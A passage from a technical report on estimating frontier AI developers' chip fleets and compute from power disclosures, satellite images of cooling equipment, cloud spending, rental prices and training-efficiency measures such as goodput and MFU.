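| Average load as a share of electrical capacity | 58% | 48–70% | Scenarios of Guidi and colleagues |
| Peak PUE | 1.2 (hyperscalers), 1.4 (others) | 1.1–1.7 | Epoch AI's range for OpenAI's sites |
| IT overhead | 1.14 | 1.00–1.35 | Epoch AI's 90% interval |
| Server power per GB200 | 1,833 W | 1,367–2,003 W | Meta's budget and undiscounted maximum |
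| H100e per MW of IT power, H100 | 688 | 581–784 | IT overhead only |
| H100e per MW of IT power, GB200 | 1,211 | 1,022–1,380 | IT overhead only |

### OpenAI's 1.9 gigawatts

OpenAI's disclosed capacity was 0.2 GW at the end of 2023, 0.6 GW at the end of 2024 and 1.9 GW at the end of 2025. The 2025 figure probably excludes the chips Microsoft itself uses to serve OpenAI's models. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that these chips amount to about 25% of OpenAI's own compute, and at most 50%.

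Epoch AI first converts the 1,900 MW into IT power with three corrections. The first is for rounding, since the true number could be up to 50 MW higher or lower. The second is for what OpenAI meant by the figure. Epoch assigns a 90% chance that it meant IT power, give or take 5%, and a 10% chance that it meant facility power, in which case Epoch divides by a PUE of 1.1 to 1.7. The third is for possible errors in OpenAI's total, which Epoch multiplies by a factor between 0.90 and 1.20, with a median of 1.04. Multiplying the medians gives 1,900 × 0.99 × 1.04 = 1,956 MW. The simulation gives 1,950 MW, with a 90% interval of 1,441 to 2,291 MW.

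Epoch next estimates the chip mix. OpenAI mostly rents Nvidia chips on multi-year contracts, so Epoch assumes that chips stay in the fleet once they arrive and that each year's additions match what Nvidia was selling at the time. Unlike in the count of Google's chips, the deployment lag of 0.5 to 2 quarters affects only the estimated mix of models, because OpenAI's power figure already excludes chips that are not yet running. Nvidia started selling Blackwell chips around the end of 2024, so a longer lag means fewer of them in the 2025 additions. The central estimate is about 1.48 Hopper chips for each Blackwell, plus some older A100s.

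At an overhead of 1.14, 1,950 MW would run 1.34 million H100e if all the chips were Hoppers and 2.36 million if all were GB200s. Epoch AI's chip mix averages about 892 H100e per MW, which gives the estimate of 1.74 million H100e (1.25 to 2.19 million).

Moving each input to the ends of its 90% interval, while keeping the others at their medians, shows which inputs matter most. The resulting effects are hand calculations, except for the effect of the lag (a factor of 0.83 to 1.16), which is Epoch AI's own figure.

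| Input | 90% interval | Fleet if only this input changes (H100e) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rounding | −34 to +34 MW | 1.71–1.77 million |
| IT or facility power | 0.73 to 1.05 | 1.28–1.85 million |
| Accuracy of OpenAI's total | 0.90 to 1.20 | 1.51–2.01 million |
| IT overhead | 1.35 to 1.00 | 1.47–1.98 million |
| Deployment lag | 2.0 to 0.5 quarters | 1.44–2.02 million |

Uncertainty about what "1.9 GW" means is the largest source of error, at about 30% of the squared error, and it almost entirely lowers the estimate. The lag accounts for slightly less, and the overhead and the accuracy of OpenAI's total account for about a fifth each. No single input dominates as it did in the DeepMind estimate. If OpenAI confirmed that it meant IT power, the bottom of the interval would rise from 1.25 million to roughly 1.35 million and the top would barely move.

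Epoch AI thinks OpenAI meant IT power because the industry usually quotes capacity that way, and because facility power would imply a surprisingly small fleet of just over 1 million H100e. The second reason seems weaker. With a PUE of 1.37, the middle of Epoch's range, the fleet would be about 1.3 million H100e. It falls to just over 1 million only with a PUE of 1.7, which would be very high for new AI data centers. The argument also uses an expected fleet size to choose between IT and facility power, so the resulting estimate is not fully independent of whatever shaped that expectation, such as OpenAI's spending.

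The model has no separate input for some possible errors. If the cloud companies that serve OpenAI limit the power of their GB200s as Meta does, each Blackwell needs about 1,800 W of IT power instead of 2,090 W, and the central estimate rises to about 1.9 million. It would also rise if OpenAI received new chips earlier than the average Nvidia customer. Power grew from 0.6 to 1.9 GW in a year, or about 10% per month, so if the 1.9 GW figure actually described the end of January, it would be about 10% too high for December.

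### Anthropic's mixed fleet

Anthropic's power is harder to convert into chips because its fleet combines Nvidia GPUs, Google TPUs and Amazon's Trainium2 chips. Epoch AI estimates that a megawatt of IT power runs 945 H100e of OpenAI's mix of Hopper and Blackwell chips, 1,009 H100e of Google's recent TPUs or 754 H100e of Trainium2. It uses a combined figure of 977 H100e for the first two. Amazon has not published Trainium2's power use, so Epoch estimates it at 871 W per chip.

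The share of Anthropic's power that goes to Trainium2 is also uncertain. Epoch AI's median estimate is 52%, with an interval of 35 to 70%, largely because Amazon's Project Rainier campus in Indiana had over 600 MW of IT power in late 2025 and Anthropic was presumably its main or only user. Amazon's reported total of 1.4 million Trainium2 chips provides a check. Those chips would need about 1.2 GW, so if Trainium2 used half of Anthropic's 1.4 GW, Anthropic was using 58% of them, which is plausible for Amazon's largest outside customer. Raising the Trainium2 share from 20 to 80% lowers the fleet estimate by only 15%, from 1.3 to 1.11 million H100e.

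With uncertainty about each chip's efficiency included, the mixed fleet averages 865 H100e per MW, with an interval of 747 to 1,019, or an error factor of 1.17. Total power has an error factor of 1.38, because Epoch allows a range of 1.0 to 1.9 GW around the 1.4 GW in OpenAI's memo. Combining efficiency and power gives 1.19 million H100e (842,000 to 1.72 million), an error factor of 1.43, compared with 1.32 for OpenAI.

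The rival's memo therefore contributes about four-fifths of the squared error, and the mixed fleet only one-fifth. If the mix and efficiency were known exactly, the factor would still be 1.38. It is also unclear whether the memo's figure is too high or too low. OpenAI had a reason to make a competitor look small, but Anthropic's cloud spending in 2025 was only about 42% of OpenAI's, which would suggest that 1.4 GW is too high.

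Anthropic's fleet is unlikely to have been far below the interval, given the known sites. Epoch AI estimates that the Indiana campus had about 700,000 Trainium2 chips, or 470,000 H100e, at the end of 2025. An Amazon campus in Mississippi, probably also for Anthropic, had around 200,000 H100e. Anthropic was also renting Nvidia chips and TPUs.

### Rated and measured draw

All of these conversions use rated power, the maximum a manufacturer or operator plans for. Servers normally draw less, and the difference matters when an estimate starts from an electricity bill or a meter reading.

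Newkirk and colleagues measured the gap for servers with eight H100s. They combined readings from one server at Brookhaven National Laboratory, taken every five minutes, with public benchmark data from a cloud company that ran 1, 8 or 64 servers and recorded power about every two seconds. The dataset has 116,646 observations of nine training workloads. They weighted each workload equally so that long runs on many servers would not dominate.

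Training a 13-billion-parameter language model on one server had the highest average power draw, at 7.79 kW, or 76% of the 10.2 kW rating. A much larger model on 64 servers averaged 7.67 kW per server. An image classifier with small batches averaged only 4.6 kW because its GPUs were busy 36% of the time.

| Equipment and activity | Draw as a share of rated power |
| --- | --- |
| H100 server, idle | 18% |
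| H100 server, image classifier with small batches | 45% |
| H100 server, language model training | 58–76% |
| H100 server, stress test of all processors | 82% |
| B300 chip, image models that suit it badly | 36–53% |
| B200 and B300 chips, large vision transformer | 95–97% |

The last two rows come from *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (Zand, Nguyen and Runesha, 2026), which measured individual Blackwell chips. These percentages are not directly comparable with those for whole servers, because a chip can reach its limit while its server does not. A server's rating allows for all its parts peaking at once, which rarely happens. *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (Vercellino, Willard and colleagues, 2026) reports that H100s reached 696 W of their 700 W limit in a stress test. But when 16 four-chip servers trained an image generator, their total power fluctuated between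 about 12 and 48 kW, against a theoretical maximum of 56 kW.

The best data for newer racks also come from Meta. With chips limited to 1,020 W, a GB200 rack running a language-model benchmark drew close to its budget of about 49 kW, which is 68% of the undiscounted maximum. Ardestani and colleagues got this number from the 70th percentile of the readings because the sensors in the racks' power supplies consistently read too high.

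Dividing metered energy by rated power underestimates the number of chips, which is more dangerous than overestimating it for a verifier looking for undeclared chips. Newkirk and colleagues estimate that 20,000 H100s training for 90 days would use 49 GWh, including cooling and electrical losses, while a calculation from rated power gives 68 GWh. An analyst who had only the 49 GWh figure and divided by rated power would infer 14,400 chips, which is 28% too few.

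Power estimates are much more accurate when the workload is known. The researchers' statistical model, which predicts power from the type of model and the arithmetic per server, had an average error of about 11% on the workloads used to build it and 5% on four others. Using the power ratings instead gave errors of 27% for the chips alone and 37% for the whole server. But the largest commercial runs use tens of thousands of chips, far more than any run in this dataset, and may behave differently.

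A verifier often can't assume that the chips were training. For the same 90 days, the energy in the example could also supply 17,400 H100s at the stress-test level or 81,000 idle ones. Energy alone therefore gives a fairly firm minimum for the number of chips but only a very loose maximum, and it misses chips that are switched off. Baker and colleagues propose on-site power meters as one way to estimate a data center's total compute, but a verifier would still need to know what the chips were doing to convert the readings into compute.

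High power draw doesn't necessarily mean that chips are doing useful work. When thousands of GPUs train one model, they pause together to exchange results, and the sudden drops in power demand can disturb the grid. Meta fills these pauses with meaningless arithmetic, which can draw nearly 800 W per GB200.

The opposite mistake is to divide a capacity figure by measured draw. If OpenAI's 1.9 GW is the sum of equipment ratings, dividing it by the draw measured in training, which was 76% of the rating, would give 31% too many chips. If its cloud companies planned their capacity around expected draw, as Meta did, it is correct to divide by a figure lower than the rating. OpenAI has not said which method its figure reflects, and Epoch AI's interval for IT overhead probably covers only part of this uncertainty.

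### Estimates from satellite images

When nobody discloses a site's power, analysts can estimate it from the cooling equipment, which in modern AI data centers usually stands outside the building or on its roof. Epoch AI compared the specifications of hundreds of cooling products and found that capacity depends closely on the type of unit, the number and diameter of its fans and its floor area. It counts the units in a satellite image and calculates:

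IT power = capacity per unit × number of units ÷ cooling overhead

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Multiplying the result by the peak PUE gives facility power.

At a Google building in Omaha, Epoch AI saw seven cooling towers with two 5.5-meter fans each and estimated a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The water flow stated in a permit converts to 211.7 MW. Epoch describes one other comparison with a known capacity as equally close. Where it had a less direct reference, such as IT power calculated from a known number of chips, its estimates were 77% to 118% of the reference value.

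These results probably overstate the method's accuracy, since Epoch AI adjusted the model using the same reference data. The product specifications suggest that true capacity could be up to twice or half the estimate, depending on how the operator runs the equipment. Epoch says 80% of its IT power estimates should be within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. If the errors are lognormal, that corresponds to a factor of about 1.54 for a 90% interval. This is wider than the interval for OpenAI's entire fleet, even before any conversion to chips.

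Misidentifying the equipment can cause much larger errors. When Epoch AI analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater site in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for cooling towers and estimated 1.5 GW, which was unrealistic for a building of that size. Some of Amazon's standard buildings have no cooling equipment easily visible from above, although each can house tens of thousands of Trainium chips.

Other evidence can narrow the range. For OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, Epoch AI compared six estimates of facility power per building, based on evidence such as reported capacity, cooling equipment and chip counts. The estimates ranged from 139 to 190 MW, and Epoch settled on 147 MW. Permits for backup generators used to be a good guide to peak load, but the largest AI sites increasingly install less backup than they would need to run at full power.

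The images don't show the chips inside either. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* lists 237 MW of IT power and 199,000 H100e as of September 2026, or 840 H100e per MW. Epoch inferred a mix of four TPU models from which models were available when the buildings opened. If the site had the TPU mix that Epoch assumes for Anthropic, the same power would run 239,000 H100e.

Satellite estimates are more useful for checking a claim about one site than for estimating a developer's total compute. As of December 2026, Epoch AI's database covered an estimated 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with an interval of 30 to 79%. Even when Epoch has measured a site well, it often doesn't know which developer is using the chips. For example, it lists DeepMind as the user of the Omaha site but marks that as speculative.

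## Converting spending into chip-hours

Leaks often reveal how much a developer spends on renting chips but not what hardware it rents. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024 and $16.3 billion in 2025. Anthropic reportedly spent $2.5 billion and $6.8 billion in the same years. To estimate the number of rented chips at the end of a year, an analyst divides the annual rate of spending at that date by the product of the price per chip-hour and the 8,760 hours in a year.

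Neither the rate nor the price is public. Epoch AI's spending model gives 1.64 million H100e for OpenAI at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.14 to 2.41 million. The spending estimate has an error factor of 1.45, compared with 1.32 for the power-based estimate. Epoch AI relies on the power figure because OpenAI disclosed its year-end capacity directly, while the spending model needs extra assumptions to turn yearly totals into a year-end rate.

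### From annual totals to a year-end rate

A growing company spends more in December than in January, so its annual total is lower than its year-end rate. If spending grows at a constant percentage rate, two annual totals are enough to calculate the rate at the turn of the year between them. With G for the later total divided by the earlier one:

rate at the turn of the year = later total × ln G ÷ (G − 1)

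The annual rate of spending at the end of the later year is G times the rate at the end of the earlier year. For OpenAI, G is 2.40, so spending ran at about $10.2 billion a year at the end of 2024 and $24.4 billion a year at the end of 2025. The later rate is 50% above the 2025 total of $16.3 billion, so an analyst who used that total as the year-end rate would estimate a fleet one-third too small.

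Epoch AI's central estimate of 1.64 million H100e corresponds to about $1.70 per H100e-hour at a spending rate of $24.4 billion a year. That spending rate is an extrapolation, because no total for 2026 was available. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, has testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Applying the formula to the totals for 2025 and 2026 gives a rate of $27.1 billion a year at the end of 2025, which would raise the fleet estimate to 1.82 million H100e. But the $50 billion was a plan, and OpenAI may have spent more or less.

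Reported totals for Anthropic's spending cover periods before and after the end of 2024. Assuming constant growth, Anthropic was spending about $4 billion a year at that point. Epoch AI's model also allows for uneven growth, letting the growth rate within 2025 range from 10% lower to 50% higher than the average, with a median 16% higher. If spending grew faster during 2025 but reached the same total, it must have started the year lower, so the central estimate drops to $3.58 billion a year.

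| Input or result | Central value | 90% interval | Error factor |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Spending in 2024 | $2.50 billion | $2.07–2.99 billion | 1.20 |
| Spending in 2025 | $6.78 billion | $5.66–8.18 billion | 1.20 |
| Growth within 2025, relative to average | 1.16 | 0.90–1.51 | 1.30 |
| Rate at the end of 2024 | $3.58 billion a year | $2.73–4.47 billion | 1.28 |
| Price per H100e-hour | $1.95 | $1.51–2.52 | 1.29 |
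| Anthropic's fleet, end of 2024 | 209,000 H100e | 145,000–298,000 | 1.43 |

By a hand calculation, the price accounts for about half of the squared error in the fleet estimate, the growth path for a little over a quarter, and the reported totals for the rest. So even audited totals for both years would leave most of the uncertainty.

For OpenAI at the end of 2024, the spending model gives 506,000 H100e (297,000 to 773,000), about a third more than the 384,000 estimated from power. The intervals overlap, so the two estimates are compatible. Spending of $10.2 billion a year implies a price of $2.30 per H100e-hour for the larger fleet and $3.03 for the smaller one. The higher price is close to the 2023 rate for a one-year H100 rental, so the smaller fleet would make sense if OpenAI was still paying mostly under old contracts.

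### Rental prices since 2023

The available prices come from different kinds of contract, so the table below shows whether prices rose or fell more reliably than it shows by how much.

| Date | Kind of price | Dollars per H100e-hour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2023 | H100, one-year rental | About 3.00 |
| 2024 | H100, one-year rental | Low 2s |
| August 2025 | Four Nvidia models, three-year rental | 1.30–1.60 |
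| October 2026 | H100, completed rentals | 2.74 |
| October 2026 | H100, advertised on-demand rates | 3.53 |
| November 2026 | SpaceX's Blackwell chips, after a price cut | About 4.35 |

The August 2025 range comes from a SemiAnalysis survey, which found $1.30 an hour for an H100, $1.60 for an H200, $3.30 for a GB200 and $3.96 for a GB300. A GB200 counts as 2.53 H100e, so its $3.30 comes to $1.30 per H100e-hour. Dividing spending by $3.30 instead would undercount H100e by 60%.

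GPU-hour prices fell until 2025 and then rose. By May 2026, according to Epoch AI, they had risen about 30% since the start of the year, probably because OpenAI and Anthropic were buying so much capacity. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) gives the two October figures. The lower one is an index of completed rentals from smaller specialist cloud companies, weighted toward larger deals, and the higher one is the median of 36 advertised rates. The figures use different data and dates, so the 29% gap is only a rough measure of how far advertised rates exceed what customers pay.

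Part of the apparent rise since August 2025 also comes from comparing different contracts. A 30% increase on the survey's $1.30 for an H100 gives $1.69, far below $2.74. Prices may have kept rising after May, but the October index may also include more short rentals.

Then in November the market seemed to weaken. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden surplus. Parekh (2026), in *AI*, reports that SpaceX cut its hourly rent for a Blackwell chip from $15.50 to about $11, or from about $6.10 to $4.35 per H100e-hour.

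### Contract length

A contract's length can affect its price more than its date does. *Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compared prices per megawatt across contracts of different lengths. CoreWeave got about $40 million per megawatt-year on commitments of three to six months. IREN, a smaller cloud company, got over $20 million on recent three-year contracts. Five-year contracts brought in $9.7 million to $18.7 million.

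If all these megawatts are IT power running GB200s, at 1,211 H100e per megawatt, the prices come to about $3.80 per H100e-hour for the short commitments, $1.90 for three years and $0.90 to $1.75 for five. The conversion is rough because the contracts cover different chips and may not define a megawatt the same way. Still, the short commitments cost two to four times as much as the five-year ones, and prices overall vary far more than Epoch AI's range of $1.50 to $2.50 for Anthropic in 2024.

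OpenAI rents mostly on long contracts, typically five years according to SemiAnalysis, so its bill for a given month reflects prices from several earlier years. The end-2025 estimate implies a price of $1.70, slightly above the August 2025 survey range, roughly as expected if some of the fleet was still on more expensive contracts from 2024. Dividing the same bill by October 2026's $2.74 would give only 1.02 million H100e.

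Assuming too high a price per chip-hour makes the estimated number of chips too low. A verifier looking for undeclared compute should therefore try the lowest plausible price as well as the most likely one. For OpenAI at the end of 2025, a price of $1.30 per chip-hour would give an estimate of 2.14 million H100e.

### Cheaper in-house chips

Most published rental prices are for Nvidia chips, but Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips can be much cheaper. SemiAnalysis estimates that a TPUv7 costs 44% less per chip-hour to own and run than a GB200 with a similar rated speed. Google also doesn't pay a cloud company's profit margin when it uses its own chips. Epoch AI infers that DeepMind's compute costs under $1 per H100-equivalent hour.

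Alphabet spent $16.8 billion in 2025 on a budget line that is mostly AI research. If half of that went to compute, it would pay for about 960,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) running all year at $1 per H100e-hour, or 560,000 at OpenAI's implied price of $1.70. The one-half share is an assumption. Prices below $1 would imply a research fleet of 1 million H100e or more, which Epoch AI thinks may be too large.

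The price of in-house chips also affects how to read Anthropic's 2025 bill, which looks small next to the 1.19 million H100e that Epoch AI estimated from power. If its spending grew at a constant rate, Anthropic was spending about $10.8 billion a year by the end of 2025. That would pay for 1.19 million H100e at a price of $1.03 per H100e-hour, but only 720,000 at OpenAI's $1.70.

Spending concentrated late in the year would narrow the gap, but probably not by much. Anthropic reportedly spent around $3 billion on compute in the first quarter of 2026, an annual rate of $12 billion, and its spending was rising fast. The rate at the end of 2025 was therefore probably no higher than that, which still implies a price of at most $1.15 for the larger fleet. A fleet of mostly Trainium chips and TPUs might have been that cheap. OpenAI's memo may also have overstated Anthropic's power.

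### Costs that are not chip-hours

A cloud bill can include storage, ordinary servers and data transfer. Epoch AI accounts for these costs by allowing a higher effective price per chip-hour instead of subtracting them from the bill. Either correction works, but an analyst who makes both will count too few chips. If 10% of OpenAI's bill paid for these other costs and the price of $1.70 per chip-hour covered chips alone, the end-2025 estimate would fall from 1.64 million to 1.48 million H100e.

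Misreading what a spending figure covers can cause a larger error. OpenAI spent $19 billion on research and development in 2025, but only about $8 billion of that went to compute. Its total compute bill was about twice that $8 billion because it also had to serve users. Using the full research budget as an estimate of the bill would therefore be too high, and using only the research compute would be too low by about half.

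Broad accounting categories may make it hard to isolate spending on compute. SpaceX's "infrastructure and cloud computing" costs for AI rose by about $1.8 billion in 2025, but this apparently includes depreciation of networks and buildings it owns, and the 2024 level is unknown. Epoch AI estimated actual cloud rental at $1 to $2 billion a year, enough for 57,000 to 114,000 H100e at $2 an hour each. Anthropic's share-offering prospectus has a similarly broad item, with $9.7 billion for research computing and infrastructure in the first half of 2026 (Kahn, 2026, *Anthropic's S-1 makes clear it's on the hook for billions in compute*).

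Announced contracts are even less reliable, because customers usually don't pay the full rate until the capacity is running. Meta agreed to pay CoreWeave $14.2 billion through 2031, an average of about $2.3 billion a year. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, that would rent 196,000 H100e. But CoreWeave had about $2 billion of revenue in the first quarter of 2026, and only two customers, almost certainly Microsoft and OpenAI, each contributed more than 10%. Meta therefore paid at most about $200 million that quarter, or $800 million a year, enough for 68,000 H100e.

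### Who pays for hosted models

OpenAI and Anthropic have accounted differently for the models that cloud companies host, which makes their bills hard to compare.

When Amazon or Google hosts Anthropic's models, Anthropic books all the revenue, pays for the compute and gives the cloud company a share of the proceeds. Anthropic's compute bill therefore includes hosted models. When Microsoft hosted OpenAI's models before 2026, OpenAI received 20% of the revenue and did not pay for the compute. Since a renegotiation in April 2026, OpenAI no longer gets a share of that revenue. Under both arrangements, OpenAI's compute bill excludes the chips Microsoft uses for this hosting.

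Epoch AI estimates Anthropic's hosted sales in 2025 from the $360 million that Anthropic paid cloud companies as their share. Anthropic reportedly gives them about half of its gross margin on these sales. If that margin was between 40% and 80%, the cloud companies received 20% to 40% of the revenue, so the sales were worth $0.9 to $1.8 billion. Epoch AI uses roughly $1 billion, out of $4.5 billion in total revenue. Since most of Anthropic's compute went to research and training, Epoch AI puts the compute for hosted sales at only about 10% of Anthropic's total.

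At the higher end of the revenue range, the hosted part would be nearly twice as large. Its share may also have grown since then, given OpenAI's estimate that its own accounting method would cut Anthropic's early-2026 revenue rate by about a quarter.

To count hosted models for both companies, an analyst should add Microsoft's chips to OpenAI's total and keep Anthropic's unchanged. Adding 25%, which Epoch AI now treats as a high estimate, would raise OpenAI's total from 1.64 million to 2.05 million H100e. To count only chips that the developers can reassign to research, the analyst should subtract about 10% from Anthropic's total and keep OpenAI's unchanged. Comparing the two bills without either correction understates OpenAI's compute relative to Anthropic's by 10 to 20%.

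### Google's lease from SpaceX

This method can rarely be tested, because few contracts disclose both the payment and the number of chips. A lease SpaceX signed with Google in June 2026 disclosed both. Tesla North's *SpaceX Signs Massive $920 Million Monthly Cloud Deal With Google For AI* (2026) quotes the main terms from SpaceX's filing. Google pays $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029 for about 110,000 Nvidia GPUs, along with processors, memory and other components.

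The filing doesn't name the GPU model. Epoch AI presumes that they are Blackwells, which makes the lease worth about 280,000 H100e. The price is then:

$920 million × 12 ÷ (280,000 × 8,760) = $4.50 per H100e-hour

That is $11.46 per GPU-hour, close to the roughly $11 that SpaceX was asking for a Blackwell chip in November, so the assumption looks reasonable.

An analyst who knew only the monthly payment would get the following fleets, depending on the price used:

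| Price used | Dollars per H100e-hour | Fleet inferred (H100e) | Multiple of the actual 280,000 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| August 2025 survey | 1.30–1.60 | 790,000–970,000 | 2.8–3.5 |
| The same, raised by 30% | 1.69–2.08 | 610,000–750,000 | 2.2–2.7 |
| Completed H100 rentals, October 2026 | 2.74 | 460,000 | 1.6 |
| Advertised H100 rates, October 2026 | 3.53 | 360,000 | 1.3 |
| CoreWeave's short commitments | About 3.80 | 330,000 | 1.2 |

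The analyst would overcount by about 500,000 to 700,000 H100e using the survey price, which was less than a year old when the companies signed. Updating that price for the 30% rise in the market removes less than half of the excess.

The contract terms explain much of the rest. The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute* values the lease at roughly $30 billion and reports that Google called it bridge capacity to meet a surge in demand from businesses using Gemini. Either side can end the lease with 90 days' notice after December 31, 2026, so Google could leave around the end of March 2027, after paying the full fee for six months, or about $5.5 billion. Google is paying only about 20% more for this effectively short commitment than CoreWeave's customers pay for commitments of similar length.

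Google paid a reduced fee while SpaceX added capacity through September, so annualizing an early payment would understate the full annual fee. If SpaceX missed the September 30 deadline and a one-month grace period, Google could cancel or accept fewer GPUs for a proportionally lower fee. A smaller payment might therefore mean fewer GPUs at the same price per GPU.

SpaceX's other large lease was cheaper per H100e-hour. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports that Anthropic agreed in May to pay $1.25 billion a month for roughly 325,000 GPUs. About 230,000 are in Colossus 1 and amount to some 276,000 H100e. If the other 95,000 are Blackwells, the total is about 516,000 H100e and the price is $3.30 per H100e-hour. Within weeks, Google agreed to pay SpaceX 36% more per H100e-hour. One reason for the difference may be that most of Anthropic's GPUs are older Hoppers, which customers may value less than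 their rated speed suggests.

The seller's revenue doesn't help much in estimating the price. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) reports $7.56 billion of revenue for SpaceX's AI segment in the third quarter of 2026. Anthropic's full fee would account for $3.75 billion of that, but the segment also includes Google's initial payments, SpaceX's own AI products and the social network X.

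The total value of the two leases is even less useful. The payments news site PYMNTS reports that they would bring in more than $70 billion if both ran to the end, but Parekh reports that Anthropic was already returning chips by late November.

When a developer has both old long-term contracts and expensive short ones, the analyst should divide each part of the bill by its own price. Suppose a developer pays $15 billion a year at $1.50 per H100e-hour and another $15 billion at $4.50. The first part rents 1.14 million H100e and the second 380,000, for a total of 1.52 million. Using $1.50 for the whole bill would give 2.28 million, which is too high. Using $3.00, the simple average, would give 1.14 million, which is too low because the cheaper contract supplies three-quarters of the chips. The correct average price is $2.25, but an analyst can't calculate it without knowing how the bill is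 split between the contracts.

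## From chip-hours to operations performed

An exact count of a developer's chips would still not show how much computing they did. According to the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), the AI startup Reflection used 6,144 GB300 chips for 21.9 days to pretrain a language model called Beam. (Pretraining is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict text.) Epoch AI counts a GB300 as about 2.5 H100e, so at rated speed the chips could have performed 5.8 × 10²⁵ operations in that time. Training Beam took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. An analyst who knew the chips and dates exactly but assumed rated speed would overestimate the operations by a factor of 17.

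Chips perform fewer operations than their rated speed allows for three reasons. Some chips have no job to run, failures interrupt jobs, and chips usually run far below their rated speed even during a job. Epoch AI's estimate of 1.74 million H100e for OpenAI covers only capacity, so it includes chips that OpenAI rents but sometimes leaves idle.

### Idle chips and interrupted jobs

The utilization rate, or the share of chip-hours in which chips have a job, may not be close to 100% even at a laboratory that is short of chips. According to Ai2's *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, the research institute runs thousands of GPUs for about 150 researchers, who at any moment want two to three times as many as it has. Some GPUs still sat idle because Ai2 had reserved them for important projects whose teams weren't always ready to use them. Others looked busy but were running jobs that did nothing,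 which researchers had started so they would have quick access to the GPUs later.

Ai2 also recalls a search company that gave dedicated machines only to teams that could guarantee high utilization. The teams responded by adding infinite loops to their code. A developer that wanted to hide spare capacity from a verifier could do the same.

Some spare capacity is deliberate. Reflection's racks hold 72 GPUs each, but its main job used only 64 of them. The other eight were spares that ran less important work until something broke. At 64 per rack, the job's 6,144 GPUs would have taken up 96 racks, so a chip count would include all 6,912 GPUs in those racks.

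Interruptions are a separate loss, because a job keeps its chips while it restarts. Reflection measures this with "goodput", the share of a run's duration spent on training steps that end up in the final model. Goodput for Beam's pretraining was 77%, or 16.9 of the 21.9 days. The cluster was busy with other work for 1.7 days, and failures took up the remaining 3.3. The run had to recover 103 times. The median time to reach the next training step was 9.7 minutes, but the average loss was about 47 minutes, presumably because some outages were long and each restart repeated work done since the last saved copy. After Reflection fixed several problems, goodput rose to 92% for the last fifth of the training steps.

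With goodput included, the formula for operations becomes:

operations = chip-hours × rated speed × utilization rate × goodput × MFU

This gives the number of operations that contributed to a result. The chips also performed operations in steps that Reflection later discarded, and a rule on training compute would have to specify whether those count.

### Calculating model FLOP utilization

To calculate the MFU of a training run, an analyst needs to know how much arithmetic the model required. In training, each parameter takes about six operations per token (a token is a word or part of a word). *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the six as one multiplication and one addition when the model makes its prediction, and twice as many when the training software works out how to correct it. For a dense model, which uses all its parameters for every token, this gives:

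MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second ÷ (number of chips × rated speed)

Beam is not dense. It is a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a small part of the network, so the number to use is its 23.4 billion active parameters and not the full 501.3 billion. Reflection trained it on 23.8 trillion tokens in 21.9 days, or 12.6 million tokens per second, and gives the chips' rated 16-bit speed as 2,250 trillion operations per second:

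(6 × 23.4 × 10⁹ × 12.6 × 10⁶) ÷ (6,144 × 2.25 × 10¹⁵) = 12.8%

This figure is low partly because it covers the whole 21.9 days, including the interruptions. Reflection reports an MFU of 21% when the run went smoothly and 18% on average. The average was lower because the chips needed about half an hour after a typical restart to regain 90% of their normal speed. Multiplying 18% by the goodput of 77% gives 13.9%, close to the 12.8% calculated from tokens and days. The difference may arise because an average over training steps gives slow steps too little weight.

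The factor of six leaves out attention, the part of the model that relates each token to earlier ones. Attention takes more arithmetic as texts get longer. It added only about 2% in Beam's pretraining, but it can add much more. *Format-Aware Fusion for Fast FP4 Pretraining* (2026) counts 45.0 billion operations per token for the parameters of an 8-billion-parameter model and another 12.9 billion for attention over 8,192 tokens, an increase of 29%.

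Hardware FLOP utilization is a similar measure that also counts repeated work. To save memory, engineers often discard intermediate results and recalculate them when needed. NVIDIA (2026) points out that this can raise hardware FLOP utilization without making training faster. If the chips repeat the whole prediction step, they perform eight operations per parameter instead of six, so a hardware FLOP utilization of 40% corresponds to an MFU of 30%. An analyst who confuses the two measures can therefore be wrong by a third. Reflection avoided recomputation in pretraining but used full recomputation in a later stage with long texts.

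*Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power* (2026) notes that "GPU utilization" can stay high while MFU drops, because a chip waiting for data from memory still registers as busy.

Chips fall short of their rated speed even when engineers do everything right. In *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale*, Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) ran large matrix multiplications, the main operation in AI training, on an H100. The chip's rated speed is calculated at a clock frequency of 1,830 MHz, but power and heat limits held the average to 1,352 MHz, or 74% of that frequency. Training also includes steps that take time but involve little arithmetic. According to NVIDIA, matrix multiplications made up 99.8% of the operations in one older language model but only 61% of the running time. Even if the chip had run at its full rated speed during that 61%, model FLOPs utilization (MFU) could not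 have exceeded about 61%.

Large jobs lose more time because the chips have to wait for each other. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* estimates that exchanging data takes 10 to 15% of the time with 64 GPUs. Splitting a model's layers among four groups of chips can leave the chips idle for another 15 to 25% of the time.

### Reported MFU

Forecasters often assume an MFU of about 40%. *Compute Forecast* (Dean, 2025) used that figure to convert a leading company's projected chips into operations. It was reasonable for the best runs of the time, since Meta had reported 38 to 43% for its largest Llama 3 model, which it trained on up to 16,384 H100s in 2024. More recent figures are mostly lower.

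| Run or group of runs | Chips | MFU against 16-bit rated speed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3, largest model (2024) | Up to 16,384 H100s | 38–43% |
| 608 training jobs at Nvidia (2025), average | 8 to 5,888 H100s | 25.1% |
| Jobs on 1,024 GPUs | H100s | 35.0% |
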